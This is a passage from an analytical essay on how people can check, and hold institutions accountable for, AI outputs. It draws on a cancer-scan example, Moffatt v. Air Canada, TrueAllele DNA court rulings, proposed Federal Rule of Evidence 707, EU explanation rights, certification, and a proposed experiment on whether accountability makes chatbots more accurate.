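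Understanding of this kind helps people see where else to look, though it doesn't make it any more certain that the conjecture is false. The fractions cover only one map, whereas Tao explains which features made that map work and which of them someone might vary. His explanation doesn't settle the conjecture in two dimensions, which was still open when he wrote. People can also use AI to reach this kind of understanding, as Tao did when he discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations.

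A check can replace reasons for someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true, but not for someone who wants to prove the next one. Moshkovitz still thought there might be a more natural proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and she would have had no reason to look for it if mathematicians only wanted to know what is true.

### Where checking is slow or partial

The patient can check the program's answer with a biopsy, but a biopsy is painful, carries risks and can miss a tumour. Suppose the program's "malignant" gives her an 80% chance of cancer, and a biopsy misses one cancer in ten but never gives a false alarm. If the biopsy finds cancer, she no longer needs the program's word. If it finds nothing, her chance of having cancer is still:

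(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.29

She would therefore still have to decide how much to trust the program. Checking a "benign" result takes longer, since doctors may have to watch the nodule for years. Doctors also can't do a biopsy on everyone, so for most patients they have to rely on the program's results in statistical tests.

Another difficulty is that forecasts usually can't be checked until after the decision. If a program gives a bridge a 30% chance of closing within ten years, the council still has to decide about repairs now. Even after ten years, what happens to one bridge won't show whether 30% was right, because a 30% chance is consistent with the bridge closing or staying open.

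The claim about the seeds was unusually easy to check for a historical claim because the generator left such a precise trace. Suppose instead that a chatbot cites a chronicle for the claim that a medieval king delayed a campaign because he was ill. A historian can find out in minutes whether the claim is in the chronicle, but the chronicler may have been guessing, and there may be no other record of the king's health.

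Value judgements seem harder still to check. If a chatbot advises Mary to have both breasts removed because a longer life matters more than avoiding the operation, her doctor can check the survival figures, and a philosopher can check whether the conclusion follows. Neither check shows that a longer life should matter more to her. Even a proof in Lean would show only that anyone who accepts the premises must accept the advice.

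### Making more answers checkable

Developers could train systems to supply something like a certificate with more of their answers. A scan-reading program could predict how much a malignant nodule will grow in three months, so a second scan would give some evidence without a biopsy. The bridge program could forecast what next spring's inspection will find. For the king's illness, a chatbot could predict what historians will find in a kind of record nobody has yet searched, such as the royal household's payments to physicians. With advice like Mary's, it could list factual claims separately from value judgements, so her doctor could check the facts and leave the rest to her.

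These checks would be weaker than multiplying 83 by 97. An infection can make a harmless nodule grow, and a king might have paid his physicians every month whether or not he was ill. A prediction is good evidence only if it would probably have failed if the answer were wrong. The seeds passed this test easily, because a false account of their origin had almost no chance of reproducing 160 binary digits.

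Comparator's main precaution would help here too. Before the system answers, the person who needs the answer, or someone she trusts, should write down what will count as a successful check. A hospital could decide in advance how much growth makes a nodule suspicious, so that the company selling the program couldn't choose an easier threshold after the second scans came back.

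## Can people and institutions answer for a machine?

Once a hospital has decided how to check its scan-reading program, someone still has to carry out the check and act on the result. A patient who can't do this herself may be more willing to believe a diagnosis if she knows who answers for it.

A hospital could answer for a diagnostic program by compensating patients for wrong diagnoses, having its staff give reasons when a patient challenges a result, or tracing mistakes and correcting them. It can do one of these without the others. Suppose one hospital pays generous compensation but never investigates its program's mistakes, while another pays nothing but compares every result with later biopsies and has the developer fix the faults. A patient who wants to know whether she has cancer should prefer the second hospital.

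Compensation can make diagnoses more accurate only in advance, by giving the hospital a financial reason to prevent mistakes. If a diagnosis comes with reasons, someone able to check them may find that it is wrong. Correcting mistakes improves later diagnoses, so today's patient benefits from what the hospital did about earlier patients' complaints.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. According to the airline's chatbot, customers could travel first and claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the chatbot linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid full fare and applied for a refund within a week, but Air Canada refused.

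In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Customers also had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't.

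Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care, and Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken such care. The chatbot's error alone would not have been enough. A company that tested its chatbot thoroughly and still missed a rare error might owe nothing on this kind of claim. The ruling gives customers some reason to expect companies to check their chatbots, but it does not guarantee that the answers are true.

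The strength of that reason depends on what mistakes cost the company. Suppose a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers a year, each of whom loses $650, and five of them win their cases. The company pays $3,250. If preventing the error would cost $20,000, leaving it alone is cheaper. If all 1,000 customers claimed, the company would owe $650,000 and would save $630,000 by preventing the error. Most people probably wouldn't pursue $650 for fifteen months, as Moffatt did.

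Moffatt's complaint may have improved the chatbot's answers for later customers a year before the ruling that ordered Air Canada to pay. In February 2023, three days after Moffatt emailed a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, an Air Canada representative admitted that the words were misleading and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

Rivers also gave reasons for the decision, and the calculations in them contain two mistakes. The award of $650.88 was for the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fares. The tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, a total of $1,640.36, but Rivers used $1,630.36. The reduced fare to Toronto, with the taxes and charges Rivers listed, comes to $464.23, but Rivers used $474.23. With both figures corrected, the damages should have been $670.88. Rivers was answerable for the decision in every ordinary sense,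 and that did not prevent the mistakes, but anyone can find them because Rivers showed the working.

### Two courts and one DNA program

A defendant in a criminal trial has a stronger claim to reasons than an airline customer does. The program TrueAllele analyses mixtures of several people's DNA and estimates how much more probable a mixture is if a suspect contributed to it than if an unrelated person did. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, ordinary DNA analysis linked Corey Pickett to a ski mask but could not interpret the samples from a revolver, whereas TrueAllele linked him to both items.

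Pickett's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of the company that makes the software, replied that the code had about 170,000 lines and would take one person eight and a half years to read. He also cited more than thirty validation studies, without mentioning that he and others from the company had taken part in them. The company was willing to let an expert inspect the code under video surveillance, but the expert could take only handwritten notes and would face an automatic $1,000,000 fine for breaking the agreement.

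In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey ruled that defendants who show a particular need for a forensic program's code may have it, under a court order that protects the company's secrets, and that Pickett had shown this need. The judges noted that inspections had already exposed serious errors in a breathalyser and in a DNA program used in New York City. According to Upturn, a group that filed a brief in the case, the New York program's code did not carry out the methods used in its validation studies. If so, good results in those studies were poor evidence about the program prosecutors were using. Upturn also pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's samples was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited.

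The judges also mentioned coding errors in STRmix, a rival program. Its developer, STRmix (2021), responded that several briefs in the case contained incorrect information about it.

Five years later, a federal appeals court reached the opposite result about the same program. Police had found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's ID, and TrueAllele calculated that the DNA mixture on the gun was 11.5 trillion times more probable if he had contributed to it. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Judge Bove (2026) held that this evidence was reliable enough to use at trial without disclosing the source code. Anderson's lawyers had the algorithm, a log of code changes, and the chance to run TrueAllele on about 27,000 other DNA profiles. The company had also analysed the samples with five unaffiliated programs, which gave similar results.

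The agreement between programs is good evidence against a coding error in TrueAllele, because separate teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. It is no evidence against a swapped sample, since every program analysed the same data.

The prosecution's expert estimated the chance of a false match in Anderson's case at about one in 146 trillion. Nobody could have measured an error rate that low, because showing it directly would take about 440 trillion correct results in a row. Ordinary mistakes are also far more common. If a laboratory mislabels one sample in 10,000, and one in 1,000 of those mistakes leads to a false match, labelling errors alone give a one in 10 million chance of a false match. The expert's earlier study in Virginia gave a much more believable rate of one in 20,000.

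The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. New Jersey's test was general acceptance by the relevant scientists, while the federal test is based on several signs of reliability. Anderson's lawyers also had more to work with. As Bove notes, expert evidence can be reliable enough to admit without being correct, so neither court decided whether the program was right about the defendant.

Pickett's remedy would help much less with the scan reader. People wrote the rules that TrueAllele follows, so a programmer who reads them can find a mistake. The scan reader learned from data. Its source code would show how engineers trained and ran it but not which features of a scan make it return "malignant", so a court would have to rely mainly on tests.

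### Machine evidence without an expert

In both DNA cases, lawyers could question an expert who knew the program. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would cover AI evidence offered without such an expert, as when a witness ran a facial recognition search but does not know how the system works. Judge Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes the concern that such a system's errors would stay hidden in the program, which nobody can cross-examine.

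Under the May 2026 draft, the party offering the evidence would have to show that it was helpful, rested on sufficient data, and came from reliable methods that the system had reliably applied to the case. US federal courts already require this of human experts. The party would normally still need an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced the evidence, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional cases.

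Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should usually find a system unreliable if nobody can explain its results. A party could overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and establish, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The draft thus accepts evidence of reliability in place of the system's own reasons, much as a reductionist would. The note also recommends asking whether the developer has let independent evaluators examine the system, and whether anyone has validated it in circumstances like those of the case.

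Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee published an earlier version for comment in August 2025. Most commenters thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed about whether to require an expert every time. In May 2026 the committee revised the rule but decided not to advance it. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, its parent committee sent the rule back for further study in June. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

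### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law also gives some people a right to reasons outside a courtroom. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the applicant was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into the result. The court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula or a description of every step would not be, because most people couldn't understand either. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the applicant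 may see.

This amounts to a demand for a faithful explanation, which people need to contest a decision. Such an explanation can also lead to a correction. If an applicant learns that a higher income would have changed the result, and that the company recorded the wrong income, the company can fix the record and redo the assessment. But a company could faithfully explain a scoring method that is bad at predicting who will pay their bills.

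Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with significant effects in areas such as credit, hiring and policing. It does not cover a system that reads medical scans if the system counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. The person affected asks the organisation that used the system, but that organisation may not know how the system works. A bank could explain that it refused a loan because the applicant's credit score was low, without knowing why the score was low.

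The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The right to an explanation, in Article 86, is in a different chapter from those duties, so the postponement doesn't by itself determine when people can use that right.

### Institutions that vouch

Few people could make much use of source code or a credit formula. Schmidt and Blatt argue that most users, and most people affected by a system, have to judge its reliability mainly by whether someone has certified it. Their example is KIARA, a project to develop robots that help emergency workers deal with hazards such as dirty bombs. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to a robot's software, perhaps without anyone knowing how well each of them tested their part. A police officer who sends the robot into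 a suspected bomb laboratory can't investigate this, but certifiers could if there are industry standards for them to apply.

Certifiers also have to consider who will use the system. Suppose the robot's screen displays "door, 100%". A beginner may conclude that a door is certainly there, while someone who knows the software's limitations will be more cautious. Schmidt and Blatt infer that the same output can be part of a reliable way of forming beliefs for one person and an unreliable way for another. A certificate that covers only the robot's accuracy would leave this out. The accuracy required also depends on the moral stakes, so a robot accurate enough to look for doors may not be accurate enough to look for bombs.

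*Putting explainable AI in context* makes a similar case about medicine. It cites Helen Nissenbaum's point that patients accept a surgeon's consent form because they already trust medicine as an institution, with its long training, certification, professional codes and oversight by colleagues. What the form says about the risks doesn't create that trust. On this view, accuracy scores and heat maps can't make doctors trust a program unless the doctors also have reason to trust the people who designed it.

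This trust may be misplaced. *Institutional Opacity, Epistemic Vulnerability, and Institutional Testimonial Justice* argues that large and complex institutions tend to be opaque themselves, and can fail to live up to the values they announce. A patient who can't see how a program reaches its conclusions may not be able to see how the hospital committee decided to approve it either.

Approval is valuable only if the institution would probably have refused a bad system. Suppose half of all scan-reading programs are good, and a certifier approves 95% of the good ones. An approved program then has a 51% chance of being good if the certifier also approves 90% of the bad ones, and an 83% chance if it approves 20% of them. A patient needs to know how often the certifier rejects systems, and whether anyone later found faults in the ones it approved.

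The same test applies to outside evaluators of AI companies. Suppose a company lets an evaluator examine its models and internal records and write a report. If the company can veto the report, it can suppress criticism, so a favourable report is weak evidence. A favourable report is much stronger evidence if the company can only remove confidential details, because the evaluator can still contradict the company in public.

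Even then, the main evidence may be among the confidential details, and readers would have to take the evaluator's word for the conclusion. This would be the kind of dependence Hardwig described, since the chain would end with people who had seen the evidence.

Such an evaluator would not vouch for each answer a chatbot gives. If the report covered only whether a model could help someone break into computer networks, a patient couldn't infer that the model was right about her lung. She needs independent evaluators who have tested the model's diagnoses.

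### Blame without the means to check

The most serious objection is that people may end up answering for claims they could not check. Sparrow and Flenady raised it about those who vouch for machines. AIhub discusses the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for the position of people who absorb the liability when an automated system fails. It also describes workers who continually correct a system's failures but have no authority to fix the causes. When they report an error, the company uses the report as training data rather than treating it as a professional judgement.

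Suppose a radiologist has to sign 400 of the program's results in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. The program is wrong about 20 of them, and at that speed she notices two. Her signature gives the other 18 patients someone to blame, but it doesn't help them get a correct diagnosis. It may even harm them if they would otherwise have asked for a second opinion. This problem could spread. Marchal and colleagues warn that human review of AI agents' work may become obsolete.

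One reply is that responsibility belongs to the people who control the working conditions. The radiologist can't lengthen her day, but the hospital's managers can give her fewer scans or stop using the program. Peters likewise ties responsibility to control, not to full understanding. The reply is a good one when managers have this control, and holding them responsible gives them a reason to listen when she reports an error.

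The hospital could also ask her to vouch for less. She could confirm that she had looked at the scan for 72 seconds and seen no reason to disagree, which is true and tells the patient how little checking took place. In Ortmann's example, AlphaFold2, the testers likewise had to answer for how they ran the test but not for how the network worked.

Compensation needn't depend on whether anyone could have checked what the machine said. The law could require a company to pay for its chatbot's false statements even if it had taken reasonable care, because it chose to use the chatbot and profits from it. The company could insure itself, and nobody would have to pretend that an employee should have spotted the error. This seems fair to a company that knew the rule in advance, but the customer still wouldn't have anyone who could explain the mistake.

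The objection is therefore strong against blaming a radiologist for every result she signs, but much weaker against blaming an organisation that chose to use a program and could have chosen not to.

### Testing whether accountability improves accuracy

Researchers could test whether accountability makes AI statements more accurate by randomly assigning several hundred companies with customer-service chatbots to four groups. The first group would automatically pay customers for each confirmed false statement. The second would have an employee give reasons for any answer a customer challenged. The third would have to trace and correct each confirmed error within a week, and the fourth would carry on as before. Before the experiment and six months into it, independent testers would pose as customers and ask questions the companies had not seen.

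The testers would have to count refusals as well as errors. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A company afraid of paying for errors might stop it from answering the 200 hardest, including 140 it would have got right. Its accuracy would rise from 90% to 95% (760 out of 800), so customers would have more reason to believe the answers they get, but they would get 140 fewer correct ones.

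The researchers would need about 3,200 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8%. In practice they would need more, because answers from the same company tend to share faults. They would also need to record how many misled customers noticed the error and complained, since these arrangements can do little about mistakes that nobody reports.

If errors decreased in the group that paid compensation, knowing that a company was liable would give customers some reason to believe its chatbot. If they decreased only in the group that had to make corrections, customers would have more reason to ask how a company deals with mistakes than whether it pays for them. If they decreased only on questions that customers had already complained about, the companies would have fixed just those answers, and a customer with a new question would have no more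 reason than before to believe the reply.
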